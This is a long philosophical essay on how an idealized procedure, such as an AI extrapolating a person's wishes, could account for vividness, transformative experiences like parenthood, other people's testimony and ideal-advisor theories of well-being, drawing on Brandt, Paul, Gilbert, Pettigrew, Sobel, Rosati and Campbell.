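Brandt's phrase "ideally vivid" was supposed to settle such questions. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, information is ideally vivid when the person takes it in while alert, in plenty of detail, without doubting it, and perhaps more than once. They are sensible conditions, but they do not determine whether the person should learn the facts from a leaflet or a film. A smoker could meet all of these conditions by reading a detailed leaflet repeatedly and still want to smoke.

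Philosophers have appealed to vividness at least since Hume, who thought that impressions, such as sensations and emotions, differ from ideas in their "force and vivacity". Vividness has proved hard to explain. In *Imaginative Vividness* (2017), Amy Kind looked for an account of what makes one imagining more vivid than another, and concluded that the notion is too poorly understood for philosophical claims to rest on it.

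An account can be vivid in at least three senses. It can be detailed, resemble perception, or stir emotion, and it can easily do one of these without another. A tax return is detailed but not gripping. A nightmare can be terrifying even if the dreamer never clearly sees what is chasing them. Someone with good visual imagery can picture a coffee cup almost as if they were seeing it, and feel nothing.

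Detail is too weak for Brandt's purposes, as the long leaflet shows. Emotional force is the property that changes desires, but if "ideally vivid" means "having the ideal emotional force", the definition needs a standard for how much force is ideal. More force is not always better, since watching a film of one plane crash every night for a month could make a person drive everywhere, even though they know that flying is safer. The viewer also needs to give uneventful flights their due weight, and it is hard to say what an ideally vivid representation of ten million of them would be.

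Sennett makes the related point that vividness, repetition and good timing are no more obviously parts of understanding a fact than relaxation is. Brandt keeps the first three but forbids relaxation, without giving a reason. He could say that vividness brings out what is in the facts, whereas relaxation adds something from outside. But to tell the two apart, he would need to know how strongly the facts ought to move someone neither relaxed nor tense.

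That leaves resemblance to perception, or to the experience itself.

### Choosing a medium

One possible reply to Velleman is to present the facts in every medium, so that the would-be smoker reads the leaflet, watches the film, studies the survival tables and imagines climbing the stairs. This has some appeal, because a desire that survives all of these is better established than one that has survived only a leaflet. But no set of representations is complete, since someone could always make another film. The proportions also matter, and the order might too. Ten films and one table would probably have a different effect from one film and ten tables, particularly in a procedure that works by repetition.

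A more modest version would count a desire as rational only if it survives exposure to the facts in each medium separately. This gives a clear answer when the result is the same in every medium. Otherwise, an AI could follow Yudkowsky's advice for unpredictable extrapolations and leave the person's options open. How serious a drawback this is depends on how often the results differ, and they seem most likely to differ over illness, danger and unfamiliar ways of life, where people most need help.

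Requiring the most accurate medium would exclude some representations, such as a film that gave every patient the symptoms of the sickest one, but it would not settle which accurate representation to use. A map and a photograph of the same hill can both be accurate, yet a walker learns different things from each. The survival table is accurate about how many patients live for five years and the film is accurate about the stairs, but neither contains the other's information. Even two accurate films of the same woman would have different effects if one were shot from across the street and the other close to her face.

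The person could also choose the medium themselves, which would take the choice away from the AI and respect the clause in CEV about extrapolating people as they wish. But a smoker who would rather not think about cancer will pick the leaflet. If we then ask which medium they would choose after proper reflection, we have to decide how to present the options to them.

The remaining option is to use the representation closest to the real experience. This gives "vivid" a definite meaning and explains why the film is more vivid than the leaflet, but it applies only to some facts. A survival rate is not an experience, so nothing resembles it in the required way. This option also leaves open which part of the illness to represent, since a patient has both bad nights and ordinary days. The main difficulty is that a representation, if improved enough, becomes the experience it represents. A film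 with sound is closer to the illness than a silent one, and a device that tightened the viewer's chest would be closer still. As with Cath's perfectly imagined taste, someone who perfectly imagined an hour of breathlessness would have felt breathless for an hour.

On this reply, the procedure gives the would-be smoker the sensations of lung cancer instead of only describing them, which probably breaks Brandt's own rule against artificially induced feelings. But it does not give them the experience of the illness as a whole. Much of what is terrible about lung cancer comes from believing that one has it, and they know that the device will be switched off. The procedure could supply the missing fear only by making them believe they were dying, which it cannot do because it is meant to replace false beliefs with true ones. Without the fear, they might decide that breathlessness is quite bearable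 because they had it for only an afternoon.

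## Becoming a parent or a vampire: can other people's reports stand in?

People can use a leaflet, a film or a device that tightens the chest to convey what an illness is like to someone who has never had it. Asking patients how bad it is might be simpler. A would-be smoker would not learn what breathlessness is like from their answers, but might learn enough to decide not to smoke.

L. A. Paul doubts that answers like these are enough for some of life's largest choices. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) imagines someone who has no children but has the health and money to raise one. As guides for prospective parents advise, they decide by comparing what it would be like to have a child of their own with what it would be like to stay childless. Paul argues that nobody can choose rationally in this way, whichever option they pick. She thinks that holding one's own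 newborn is like Mary's first sight of red, and that neither looking after nieces and nephews nor listening to parents can teach someone what it is like. The person therefore has no basis for saying how good having a child would be for them. Paul adds that her argument does not depend on which theory of Mary is right, since on any of them Mary lacks something until she leaves the room.

The argument applies only to choices based on what parenthood will be like, so it does not apply to someone who has a child because the farm needs another worker.

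In Paul's other case, from her 2014 book, you have the chance to become a vampire. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, quote a passage about friends of yours who have already become vampires and say they are happy. One neighbor used to be a vegetarian who practiced Buddhism and hot yoga. A vampire bit her against her will, and she now says she loves being one. Her report is hard to use because it isn't clear that she would have been pleased to hear it before the bite.

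The vampire case combines two problems. You can't say how good life as a vampire would be for you, because you can't grasp what it is like. Even if you could, the bite would change what you care about, so you would later judge your choice by values you don't hold now. Paul calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if it teaches something one could not learn without it, and *personally transformative* if it changes the person deeply, for instance by replacing their core preferences. A *transformative experience* does both. Either kind of change can happen without the other. A first taste of Vegemite is usually only epistemically transformative, while someone's politics can drift for 20 years without any new kind of experience.

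### The arithmetic of other people's reports

In decision theory, people should choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Paul objects that a prospective parent has no values to put into this calculation. The obvious reply is that prospective parents can use the values that existing parents report.

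One of Paul's own characters, Sally, does this. She has always thought that a child would make her happy, but she decides against having one because of the evidence about other parents. Suppose that Sally values childlessness at 10. Of similar people who became parents, 60 percent report a value of 14 and 40 percent report 2. The expected value of parenthood is then:

0.6 × 14 + 0.4 × 2 = 9.2

Sally has found, without imagining a child, that she should stay childless, even though most of the parents are doing better than she expects to. Two-thirds of them would have to report 14 for the options to be equal.

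These numbers are invented. The real surveys Paul cites have mixed results. Many suggest that parents with children at home are on average less satisfied with their lives than other people, and one found that fathers were more satisfied but mothers were not.

Sally's calculation assumes that the parents' reports are accurate. In *Transformative experiences and reliance on moral testimony* (2015), Elizabeth Harman discusses one way they could be wrong. Parents are glad that their children exist, and this is reasonable even if having children made their own lives worse. A father who confuses being glad that his daughter exists with being better off may rate his life too highly. If half of the parents who reported 14 should have reported 10, the expected value of parenthood falls to 8. Harman still thinks it is generally reasonable to rely on what people say about the value of their lives.

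The calculation also puts the parents' 14 on the same scale as Sally's 10. Each parent chose a number by their own standards, and having a child may have changed those standards. If their 14 equals 16 on Sally's scale, parenthood comes to 10.4 and she should have the child.

Parents are also a self-selected group, and those who wanted children most were probably the most likely to have them. Suppose that of 100 parents, 80 had always wanted a child and 56 of those report 14. The other 20 had been unsure, and only 4 of them report 14. The overall figure is still 60 percent, but parenthood is worth 10.4 on average to people who had always wanted a child and 4.4 to people who were unsure. Sally belongs to the first group, so she would make the wrong choice if she relied on the overall average.

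She could correct for this if she knew which traits mattered. The philosopher Sarah Moss, whose argument appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, thinks we often don't know. Suppose half of the people who give birth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who might decline one does not know that her own chance is 50 percent. With parenthood, the trait that makes someone an exception may be one nobody has thought to measure. Paul suspects that more research would help only up to a point, because people need a kind of self-knowledge they lack before the experience to place themselves in the right group.

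Sally's 10 for childlessness is also uncertain, because she knows what her life without children has been like so far, but not what it would be like at 60.

### The Mystery Closet

These are familiar problems with statistics, and they would arise in much the same way if Sally were choosing between two towns she had lived in. Dougherty and his co-authors think the same is true of Paul's whole argument. They argue that Paul has shown only that we can't know what an experience is like before having it, not that we can't estimate how valuable it would be.

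In their main example, Mary learns that a funfair outside her prison has a Mystery Closet, where customers have an extremely rare experience. Thousands of people have tried it, all of them valued it greatly, and entry is free. Mary has no idea what happens in the closet, but she would plainly be rational to go in. The same reasoning works for bad experiences. People who have never been tortured can rationally refuse to be tortured for a couple of dollars.

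Other people's behavior is also evidence of what an experience is like. Mary has never drunk alcohol, but she can watch a drunk person laughing and telling friends how much she loves them, and infer that the experience is pleasant. Having had similar experiences can help too. A kindergarten teacher who loves looking after children has some reason to think he would enjoy having his own, and perhaps what Cath would call silver knowledge of it. Sharadin (2015) argues that reasonable expectations about what an outcome will be like are enough for a rational choice. Most prospective parents, for example, have some basis for such expectations because they have been short of sleep and money before.

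Dougherty and colleagues also explain why Paul's argument might seem more convincing than it is. Mary does not know whether red will frighten or delight her, and a new vampire does not know whether chicken blood will taste wonderful or revolting. Neither knows *which* experience they will have. Similarly, someone who leaves home under a gray sky does not know whether they will get wet, even though they know exactly what it is like to be wet and to be dry. Decision theory is designed to handle this kind of ignorance.

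The closet is an easy case because its customers all agree. In a harder one, Mary wonders whether to try durian, a strong-smelling fruit. A guidebook tells her that many people think it a delicacy and a minority find it disgusting. Her pen pal calls it the king of fruits, and her guards shrug. It is hard to turn this evidence into a precise probability, such as 60 percent, that she will like it. But Dougherty and his co-authors point out that messy evidence makes probabilities hard to assign even for familiar things. They borrow a case from Adam Elga in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Although everyone knows what toothpaste is like, it is just as hard to say how likely the next object is to be toothpaste.

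Paul concedes much of this. She told Dougherty and his co-authors that it can be rational to accept testimony about the closet, and that many transformative experiences pose a special difficulty because people's valuations of them vary so widely. In her own paper she allows that a perfect physical duplicate of you could have a child and tell you how to value having one. You could then use decision theory, although you probably still wouldn't know what having a child is like. She sets this case aside as science fiction, but it matters more for idealization, because an AI that extrapolated a person's wishes might have something close to the duplicate's report.

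Paul also objects to borrowed values because knowing that Vegemite will taste "delicious" is not enough. One also needs to know how intense the taste will be, she says, and only experience can teach that. But a numerical rating already includes intensity as far as it affects how much the person likes the taste. Bykvist (2019), in *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*, doubts that intensity matters in any other way, since the best wine is not the one with the most acid, sugar and tannin. He argues that if the value of an experience depends on how a person responds to it, they only need to know how they will respond.

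### A stranger's rating against a description

In two experiments published in *Science* in 2009, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and three colleagues tested how well other people's reports predict a person's reactions. In the first, women undergraduates each predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date with one of eight men, and then went on the date. According to Time's *Your neighbor probably knows better than you do what you will like* (2009), some had seen the man's photograph and a profile with details such as his age, hometown and favorite movie before predicting. Others knew only how another woman had rated a date with him, on a scale from 1 to 100. After predicting, each woman received the information she had missed, so all of them went into the date knowing the same things.

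In the second experiment, students wrote a story and learned that a peer would use it to classify them as one of three personality types. The researchers assigned everyone to type C, the unflattering one. Some students predicted their reaction after reading full descriptions of the types, and others after seeing only how one earlier student had felt about being called a type C.

| | Speed date | Personality verdict |
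|---|---|---|
| Participants | 33 women | 88 students |
| Reduction in prediction error with a stranger's report | 49% | 63% |
| Who thought the description would help more | 75% of the women for this date, 84% for a future one | Most of 63 outside judges, by a wide margin |

National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* gives the figures for what people believed about their own date and for the outside judges. The paper's abstract counts 25 people in the speed dates instead of 33, presumably because the first woman to meet each of the eight men only supplied a rating. According to Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009), both groups of women still said after the experiment that they would strongly prefer the photograph and profile next time.

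The women who were given the rating knew nothing else about the man, yet that one number led to better predictions than a profile with his photo and favorite book. This is good evidence that people can predict a verdict without understanding what is being judged. It is weaker evidence against description in general, because the profile contained so little information. Nobody compared the rating with a film of an earlier date, let alone with the detailed and repeated representations Brandt had in mind.

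Bownds (2009), in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, quotes the main limit that Gilbert and his colleagues state in their paper. A report is more accurate than imagination when people differ little from one another and imagine badly, and less accurate when the opposite is true. Gilbert and his colleagues did not claim to know which situation is more common in everyday life. The parents in Sally's survey differ a great deal. If her own chances were 60 to 40, like theirs, the rating of one parent chosen at random would match her eventual rating only 52 percent of the time and would be wrong by 12 points otherwise. She therefore needs the whole survey, preferably of people like her.

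Reports also go out of date. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) gives the example of an eight-day cruise and recommends asking someone who has just left the boat. It is harder to say when the experience of being a parent is over. The mother of a newborn and the mother of a 40-year-old could both truthfully tell Sally what having a child is like, and she would have to decide how to combine their answers.

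Later work has not changed these findings much. The title of a 2015 paper on Gilbert's publication list, Harvard University's *Scientific Papers & Chapters (by topic)*, states that asking a stranger can be as good as asking a friend. Another paper on the list is about people in different cultures ignoring others' opinions. In studies of health states, Walsh and Ayton (2009) found that other people's reports improved predictions, but that participants discounted them when they also had a description. Training people to imagine better does not seem to be a good alternative. According to a project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, such attempts have either failed or worked only in limited circumstances.

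Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, cites a 2022 meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli which found that people predict their feelings about transformative experiences no worse than their feelings about familiar events, though one might expect transformative experiences to be harder to imagine. The finding doesn't show that prospective parents know what is coming, since they may be about as wrong as people are about a promotion.

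The experiences in Gilbert's experiments were unlikely to change what the participants cared about. A woman who has been on a five-minute date judges it by much the same standards she had before. The experiments therefore support using reports to solve Paul's first problem, but not his second.

### Choosing for oneself

Paul's main objection to relying on the statistics is that the choice would not be authentic. She finds it bizarre that Sally should set aside her own feelings about children because of a survey. According to Villiger, Paul thinks an authentic choice has to come from imagining the outcome from the inside, so the choice would not be authentic even if the person somehow knew the right value without imagining it.

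Dougherty and his co-authors reply that deliberation can be first-personal in two ways: by imagining what things will be like for oneself, or by aiming to satisfy one's own preferences. They think only the second matters much to authenticity, and that a survey can serve it perfectly well. If Sally reads the survey to find out whether a child would make *her* happy, she is still consulting her own preferences. Ismael (2019), in *Experience, Transformation, and Imagination*, goes further, holding that living authentically means staying open to changes one can't foresee. She gives the example of someone who goes to a yoga class to support a friend and, three months later, is staying in her dream job at the CIA only until she can afford her own yoga studio.

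It is hard to see why authenticity should matter when an AI is only estimating what Sally would want, not choosing for her as she would. But Sally might care how the AI makes the estimate. Under one clause of CEV, people's wishes are to be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", and some people may not want theirs inferred from a survey of others. Authenticity would then be one more preference for the AI to respect, and people who prefer accuracy could waive it.

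Paul's own solution is for prospective parents to ask instead whether they want to *discover* what having a child is like, whether or not it turns out to be good. She calls the value of finding out *revelatory value*. The advantage of this approach is that people can already know whether they are curious.

Choosing an experience in order to discover what it is like works well for durian. Bykvist agrees that curiosity is a perfectly good reason to try a new fruit if nothing else is at stake. But he thinks it would sound frivolous and self-absorbed to say "I joined the war because I wanted to know how it felt to fight". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar worry about having a child, since this reason leaves out the child's interests. Villiger reports two further objections. The first is that Paul argued that the unknown value of what an outcome is like might outweigh every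 other value, but has not explained why it could not outweigh the value of discovery too. The second is that the value of discovery doesn't help someone choose between two transformative options, such as becoming a parent and entering a monastery, since both would reveal something.

### Outcomes missing from the list

Calculating expected value also requires a list of possible outcomes. Sally's had two entries, 14 and 2. Bykvist connects Paul's cases with research in economics on *awareness of unawareness*, in which someone knows that an action may have results they cannot now grasp, perhaps because they lack the concepts to describe them. The usual examples are future scientific discoveries. If Sally cannot conceive of what it is like to be a parent, she cannot put it on the list, so she cannot assign it a probability.

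Reports remove part of this difficulty. Sally can write "whatever those parents are describing" and assign it the number 14, just as Mary can write "whatever happens in the closet". Sally doesn't need the concept herself as long as someone who has it supplies the number.

Relying on other people's reports fails when nobody has had the experience. The first person to become a vampire would have no one to ask. They could add an entry for outcomes they cannot conceive of, but it is unclear what number to assign it. An AI that considered what people would want after experiences no human has had would have the same problem, unless it could compute the missing reports.

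### How much should the later self count?

Paul's second problem remains even if the reports are perfect. She describes Anne, who has always thought a child would make her miserable but has one anyway because the evidence shows she will be better off. Suppose Anne now values parenthood at 4 and childlessness at 10, and once she is a parent she is certain to value parenthood at 14 and still value childlessness at 10. Even without uncertainty, her present and later selves disagree about which is better.

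Richard Pettigrew's solution is to combine the values of a person's past, present and future selves, much as a group might combine the preferences of its members, and to give each self a weight. Leaving out past selves, let *w* be the weight of Anne's later self, so that her present self has the rest. Parenthood is worth

4 × (1 − *w*) + 14 × *w* = 4 + 10*w*

and childlessness is worth 10 whatever the weight. Parenthood wins if *w* is greater than 0.6. With equal weights it is worth 9, and Anne should stay childless.

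The threshold is sensitive to the other numbers. If motherhood would lower Anne's view of the childless life from 10 to 5, parenthood ranks higher at any weight above 0.4. If Anne instead faced Sally's odds of 60 to 40, her later self's expected value for parenthood would be only 9.2, and parenthood would not rank higher at any weight.

The weight given to a person's present and later values might depend on how long each set lasts. In an earlier blog post, *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II*, Pettigrew adds up the values a person will hold at each moment from now on, so values held longer count for more. If Anne is 30, will live to 80 and changes her mind after a year, her later values get a weight of 0.98. This seems reasonable for Anne, but the method would favor almost any lasting change. If a man turned into a contented pig early enough in life, the pig's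 values would easily outweigh the man's, and a vampire's values, held for centuries, would outweigh those of the human who had to decide.

Pettigrew does not count all values in this way. He gives three examples:

- *A water park.* You love Disney's water parks, but the waiting list for a new one is 20 years long and you know that you will have lost interest by then. He thinks only your later values matter, so you should not pay to join.
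- *Immigration.* You expect to become illiberal with age, and you can choose now the policy your country will have in 20 years. He thinks only your present values matter, because you regard the later ones as mistaken.
- *A friendship.* You can commit now to a dream job abroad that starts in 20 years, by which time you will value a new friendship much more than you do today. Here both sets of values matter, and so does how long you hold each.

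These verdicts are plausible, but it is unclear which example parenthood resembles. Sleepless nights seem like the water park, and loving one's child seems like the friendship. If Anne objects to having children because of their effect on the climate, she may regard her later view as a mistake, as in the immigration case. The weight would then depend on how Anne classifies her reasons today.

Another option is to give a later self less weight the more it differs from the present one. Derek Parfit described a young Russian socialist who will inherit a fortune and fears it will corrupt him. He asks his wife to think of him as no longer existing if he loses his ideals. Under this rule, his later self's contentment would count for little. But the rule also gives later selves the least say over the experiences that change people most, including changes for the better.

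Anne could also set the weight herself, but her present self would probably choose a low weight and her later self a high one. Rachael Briggs has suggested giving priority to the preferences a person actually has at any time in their life over those they would have had in another life. But the preferences Anne will actually have depend on her choice. She will later be glad she had the child if she has one, and will probably also be glad if she doesn't.

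CEV's clause "were more the people we wished we were" offers a possible answer. Anne's later self could count to the extent that Anne now wishes to become someone who loves being a parent. This would rule out the pig and, if she had no wish to become a vampire, the neighbor's bite. It would also rule out the woman at the CIA, who had no wish to become a yoga teacher until she was well on the way. Ismael thinks people learn what is worth wanting mainly through changes like hers.

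Paul replied in 2022 that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves like other people, when the difficulty was to see them as oneself. She also doubts that the values of different selves can be compared. Pettigrew has proposed a way to match their scales, and the result depends heavily on how they are matched. If the later Anne's 14 is equivalent to only 12 on her present scale, the threshold rises from 0.6 to 0.75.

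### Predicting the verdict

Suppose an AI could predict with certainty, from the records of similar parents or by computing Anne's response, that ten years after the birth she would value parenthood at 14. That prediction would be enough to solve Paul's first problem. The AI's ignorance of what it is like to hold a newborn would matter no more than the speed-daters' ignorance of the men they were about to meet.

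The second problem is that an experience can change the standards people use to judge it. The Mystery Closet's customers all recommend it, and we can suppose that every vampire recommends being a vampire. Most of us would enter the closet but hesitate to be bitten. The customers presumably cared about much the same things as before, and the experience pleased them by those standards, whereas the bite gave the vampires new standards. An AI that recorded only the recommendations could not distinguish the two cases.

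The AI would also need to know what each person is responding to when they give their verdict. One mother might say 14 because of her evenings with her son. Another might say it because she is glad her son exists, without having considered whether her own life is better. The AI could learn a lot about this without knowing what being a mother is like, by predicting what each mother would say if someone reminded her of her old job or asked her to leave her son's happiness out of it.

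More predictions may not settle the remaining question. Suppose the later Anne explains her change of mind by saying she had never understood what it is like to love someone that much. If she is right, her 4 was a mistake about what parenthood offered, and her later self deserves nearly all the weight. But perhaps the birth only gave her a new attachment, and her 4 was accurate by the values she had then. The neighbor might explain her love of blood in the same way, and an AI could predict both explanations word for word without knowing whether either was true.

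To find out, the AI would have to compare what Anne had imagined with what she found. On Lewis's account, knowing what an experience is like consists of abilities, including the ability to predict one's own choices, so an AI that could predict Anne perfectly might not be missing much. On Jackson's early view, or on the view that Mary gains a new concept, the AI could get every prediction right and still be unable to make the comparison. Anne can't make it before the birth either, and afterwards she has to make it with the values the birth gave her.

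## An advisor who has lived every possible life

Anne could compare motherhood with childlessness more fairly if she had lived both lives and could remember them. No real person can do that, but a philosopher who only wants to define Anne's good can imagine an ideal advisor who has done so. According to Rosati, such theories are meant to lift people out of their limited perspectives into an "unlimited bird's-eye perspective". The advisor would know what each of Anne's possible lives is like, and would come to want one of them for her, or any of several tied for best.

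Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that this approach is unworkable. As crazy88 and a co-author summarize his argument, it starts from two claims: nobody can judge certain lives without living them, and living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. Together, these claims cause trouble for each way an advisor might get to know the lives:

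- *The advisor learns about the lives from reports.* This fails for any life that a person can judge only by living it.
- *The advisor lives the lives.*
  - *In series, remembering the earlier ones.* The memories color the later lives.
  - *With amnesia, recovering all the memories at the end.* The advisor may no longer be able to appreciate what she remembers.

### Learning about lives from reports

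Reports can convey much of what a person would learn from experience. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and would be unhappy together. He also imagines a case in which he would love the taste of pineapple if he tried it. A candid friend could tell the woman about the incompatibility, and a friend who knew Sobel's tastes could tell him he would love pineapple.

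An advisor who ranks whole lives has a harder job. Suppose Fred would rate his life 9 as a monk and 8 as a sailor. As with the parents in Sally's survey, these ratings may not be on the same scale, since the monk has come to care about silence and the sailor about freedom. The advisor could collect more facts about each life, but if Sobel is right, some lives contain something that affects how good they are and that the advisor could learn only by living them.

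The philosopher Anton Tupa rejected this in a 2006 doctoral thesis. He argued that an advisor could assess a life using propositional knowledge alone, without adopting the viewpoint of the person leading it, because knowing what something is like is not evaluative in any important sense. This has some plausibility, since two people can ride the same roller coaster, both know what it is like, and disagree about whether it was worth the ticket price.

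Sobel could reply that they had different experiences, since one felt terror and the other a thrill. Severe pain is a harder case for Tupa. Someone who had never felt pain could know that people beg for it to stop, but would seem not to understand why. This person could still correctly rank a life full of pain below one without it. Tupa's claim is therefore more convincing about what an advisor needs to rank lives than about what makes them good or bad.

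### Living the lives

If reports are not enough, the advisor has to live the lives herself. Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, shows that if she lives them one after another, what she remembers from earlier lives changes how she experiences later ones. Suppose all of a person's possible lives include 1963. The news of John F. Kennedy's assassination would shock the advisor in the first life, but in every later life she would already know about it. Falling in love for the first time would lose its novelty in the same way.

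Even if the advisor tries to ignore her earlier lives, they will affect how she experiences Anne's. After raising forty children, she will not lie awake, as Anne would, wondering whether the baby is still breathing. She would learn what life is like for an unusually calm mother rather than for Anne. If she did somehow react to everything exactly as Anne would, her memories would be making no difference.

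In the amnesia version, the advisor doesn't remember her earlier lives until the end. Campbell compares each life to a dream that seems real while it lasts and that the dreamer recalls vividly on waking, along with all the earlier dreams. Every life is then as fresh to the advisor as it would be to the person leading it. Sobel considered this the most plausible way for an advisor to get the necessary experience, but he objected that suddenly recalling a life may be very different from living it with another outlook.

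Suppose the advisor remembers living as a monk who prayed every evening for forty years. The prayers brought him peace because he believed that God was listening. The advisor also remembers many lives as an atheist, and she doesn't share the monk's belief. She can remember that the prayers brought peace, but she may be unable to recover the feeling or see why it mattered so much.

Memory can be enough when the change of outlook is smaller. An adult who no longer fears the dark may remember the fear well enough to leave a light on for a child. But plenty of adults dismiss a teenager's heartbreak although they once went through it themselves. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends the advisor against Rosati's version of this worry and thinks someone with enough memory could appreciate very different viewpoints. A better memory can only help so much,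 though. If remembering evening prayer also restored the belief behind it, the advisor would become a monk again for as long as the memory lasted, and would judge the other lives as a monk.

### Conflict, madness and despair

Sobel had three further worries, which would remain even if the advisor could appreciate everything she remembered.

One problem is that a person might have too many advisors. Campbell illustrates this with Susan, who is 50. We could idealize Susan as she is now, as she was at 20, or at 5, and the resulting advisors might disagree. We might prefer to idealize her at the end of her life, when she has the most experience. But Susan has many possible futures, so she has many possible final selves.

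Crazy88 and a co-author consider three responses. Picking one moment, such as Susan's 60th birthday, seems arbitrary. Combining the advisors' wishes requires comparing how strongly each one wants something, which is as difficult as comparing the desires of different people. The third response, that all the advisors would agree, needs an argument and seems unlikely if Susan has changed her mind about anything important since she was 5.

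Another worry is that the process would drive the advisor insane. She would suddenly remember dying thousands of times, and burying most of the people she had ever loved. We could require her to stay sane, but a mind that could take in all of this calmly may be so unlike Susan's that we could learn nothing from its wishes about what is good for Susan.

Sobel also thought the advisor might conclude that the actual person would be better off dead. That is sometimes true, but the advisor might conclude it for a bad reason. After experiencing near-perfect lives, she might see Susan's life as we would see our own after an accident that left us with severe brain damage. If the best of Susan's possible lives is worth 1,000 and her actual life is worth 10, her actual life may seem wretched by comparison, even though 10 is well above zero.

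Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, dismisses madness and despair in his analysis of Sobel's paper as human weaknesses that we have no reason to expect in an ideal reasoner. This is a fair reply if the advisor only has to judge accurately, but it is less convincing if her authority comes from being a version of Susan. *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Murphy 1999) quotes Sobel as saying that the limitations we idealize away help in "shaping our capacity to value in the ways that we do". A father treasures a Saturday with his daughter partly because there won't be many more of them, and an advisor who remembers ten thousand such Saturdays might not see what was special about that one.

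### Comparing lives in pairs

Campbell keeps the amnesia but gives the advisor an easier job. She only has to judge which life felt better from the inside, not which one she wants for the actual person. Campbell calls how good a life feels from the inside its *satisfaction*. She can live each life as often as she likes, and she compares them two at a time. A life gets two points when it wins a comparison, none when it loses, and one when she can't confidently tell the two apart.

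The points are useful because the advisor's judgments don't always form a consistent ranking when some lives are too close to tell apart. Suppose the advisor can't separate life X from life Y, or Y from Z, but is sure that X felt better than Z. X gets one point for its tie and two for its win, so it scores 3. Y scores 2 for its two ties, and Z scores 1 for its single tie. The points rank X first, Y second and Z third, although the advisor was sure about only one of the three comparisons.

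Campbell expects every competent advisor to produce roughly the same ranking, because how satisfying a life feels is a fact about that life. If so, it would not matter whether we idealized Susan at 5 or at 50. He suggests that even a lab rat might be able to press levers to show which of two experiences was more satisfying. His method also answers Loeb's objection that an advisor who lived the same lives repeatedly would become bored or bitter, because amnesia makes every repetition feel like the first time.

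Campbell compares the advisor to someone who tastes 31 flavors of ice cream. By the end, the taster may have forgotten flavors 5 and 12, and another may have tasted worse because it came right after mint chocolate chip. People still trust their own judgment about ice cream, and the advisor should do better because she can return to the exact moment of each taste.

The hardest case Campbell considers is a person who could become either a sadist or a philanthropist. He concedes that nobody could fully appreciate the sadist's delight in suffering and the philanthropist's delight in relieving it at once. He replies that nobody can fully taste chocolate and strawberry at once either, yet we still compare them. The two cases differ, because enjoying chocolate does not require becoming disgusted by strawberry. But the advisor only has to report how good each life felt, and people can sometimes do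 that even for an experience that now disgusts them. For example, a recovering alcoholic may admit that the first drink was wonderful and still wish they had never had it.

This is a good defense of the amnesia model, but it changes the question from which life is best overall to which is most satisfying. Campbell accepts that a person's most satisfying life might be that of a serial killer, and that the advisor would probably not want them to have it. His ranking is therefore not a guide to a person's overall good, and he does not present it as one. Anne could use it to learn whether motherhood would feel better than childlessness, but it would not help with her worry about the climate or with deciding how much her present values should count. Campbell also admits that the advisors may disagree after all if there is no fact about how satisfying a life is, and that he knows of no adequate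 solution to that problem.

### Sympathy and obtuseness

Rosati (1995) argued that the advisor might lack the kind of character she would need to choose. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, explains the argument with another comparison to ice cream. Someone who chooses licorice over peach will have the same tastes afterwards, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of "resolute obtuseness" means deciding which sensibilities to develop and which to suppress.

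To fully appreciate the life of an obtuse man or a sympathetic one, a normal person must already be that kind of person. An obtuse man might tell his dinner host that the soup is bland, enjoy speaking his mind, and sleep well that night. A sympathetic man who said the same thing would notice the host's face and regret the remark for a week. An advisor who fully appreciated both lives would have to enjoy the freedom of not noticing the host's reaction and also care about it. Rosati thinks that the advisor would have to be such a chameleon that she would have no character of her own on which to base a preference between the two lives.

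Giving the advisor a perfect memory would weaken Sobel's objection to the amnesia model, but not Rosati's. Even if she remembers both dinners exactly as they felt, she still needs a standard for deciding which man had the better evening.

Norlin objects that Rosati never shows that such an advisor is impossible, only that trying to imagine one leads to vexing problems. This is a reasonable criticism, since our failure to imagine something is weak evidence that it could not exist. Some real people have been callous at one time and kind at another, and they usually prefer one to the other. But they tend to prefer the way they are now, so their preference might have been different if they had changed in the opposite direction. A defender of the advisor must give her a character that does not simply come from whichever life she lived last.

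Campbell thinks the lives themselves would give the advisor a perspective, just as ordinary experiences give one to a well-traveled person. He also considers an advisor who starts out obtuse and so can't appreciate other people's viewpoints on waking. Campbell expects that living so many lives would make her less obtuse. That seems likely, but then a sympathetic advisor would be judging the obtuse life. This is harmless if she only has to report how satisfying it was. If she has to say which life is better, the obtuse man could complain that she is biased against him.

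### Why listen to the advisor?

Rosati separately objected that even an advisor with a settled character may lack authority. She held that a person's good has to connect with what that person cares about, and the advisor may care about quite different things. In Norlin's example, someone freely points out their friends' faults. The advisor has to empathize with the friends to know how this makes them feel, and doing so may make her want the person to stop. But if the actual person lacks empathy, they may not care what the advisor wants. Norlin compares them to a chocolate-hater who learns that an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of themselves wants them to order black bottom pie.

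*Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the intuition behind this objection, which is that the goals we use to judge someone's life should not be completely alien to that person's own. Murphy notes a parallel in political philosophy. Rawls argued that a just society follows the principles that imaginary people would choose in an ideal situation, and his critics asked why the decisions of imaginary people should bind real ones.

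Norlin treats whether people would care about their advisor's wishes as an empirical question and leaves it open. The answer probably depends on the advice. Railton's dehydrated traveler, Lonnie, would surely take his advisor's word about the milk, because they both want him to feel better. But when the obtuse man's advisor tells him to be gentler with his friends, the two share no such goal.

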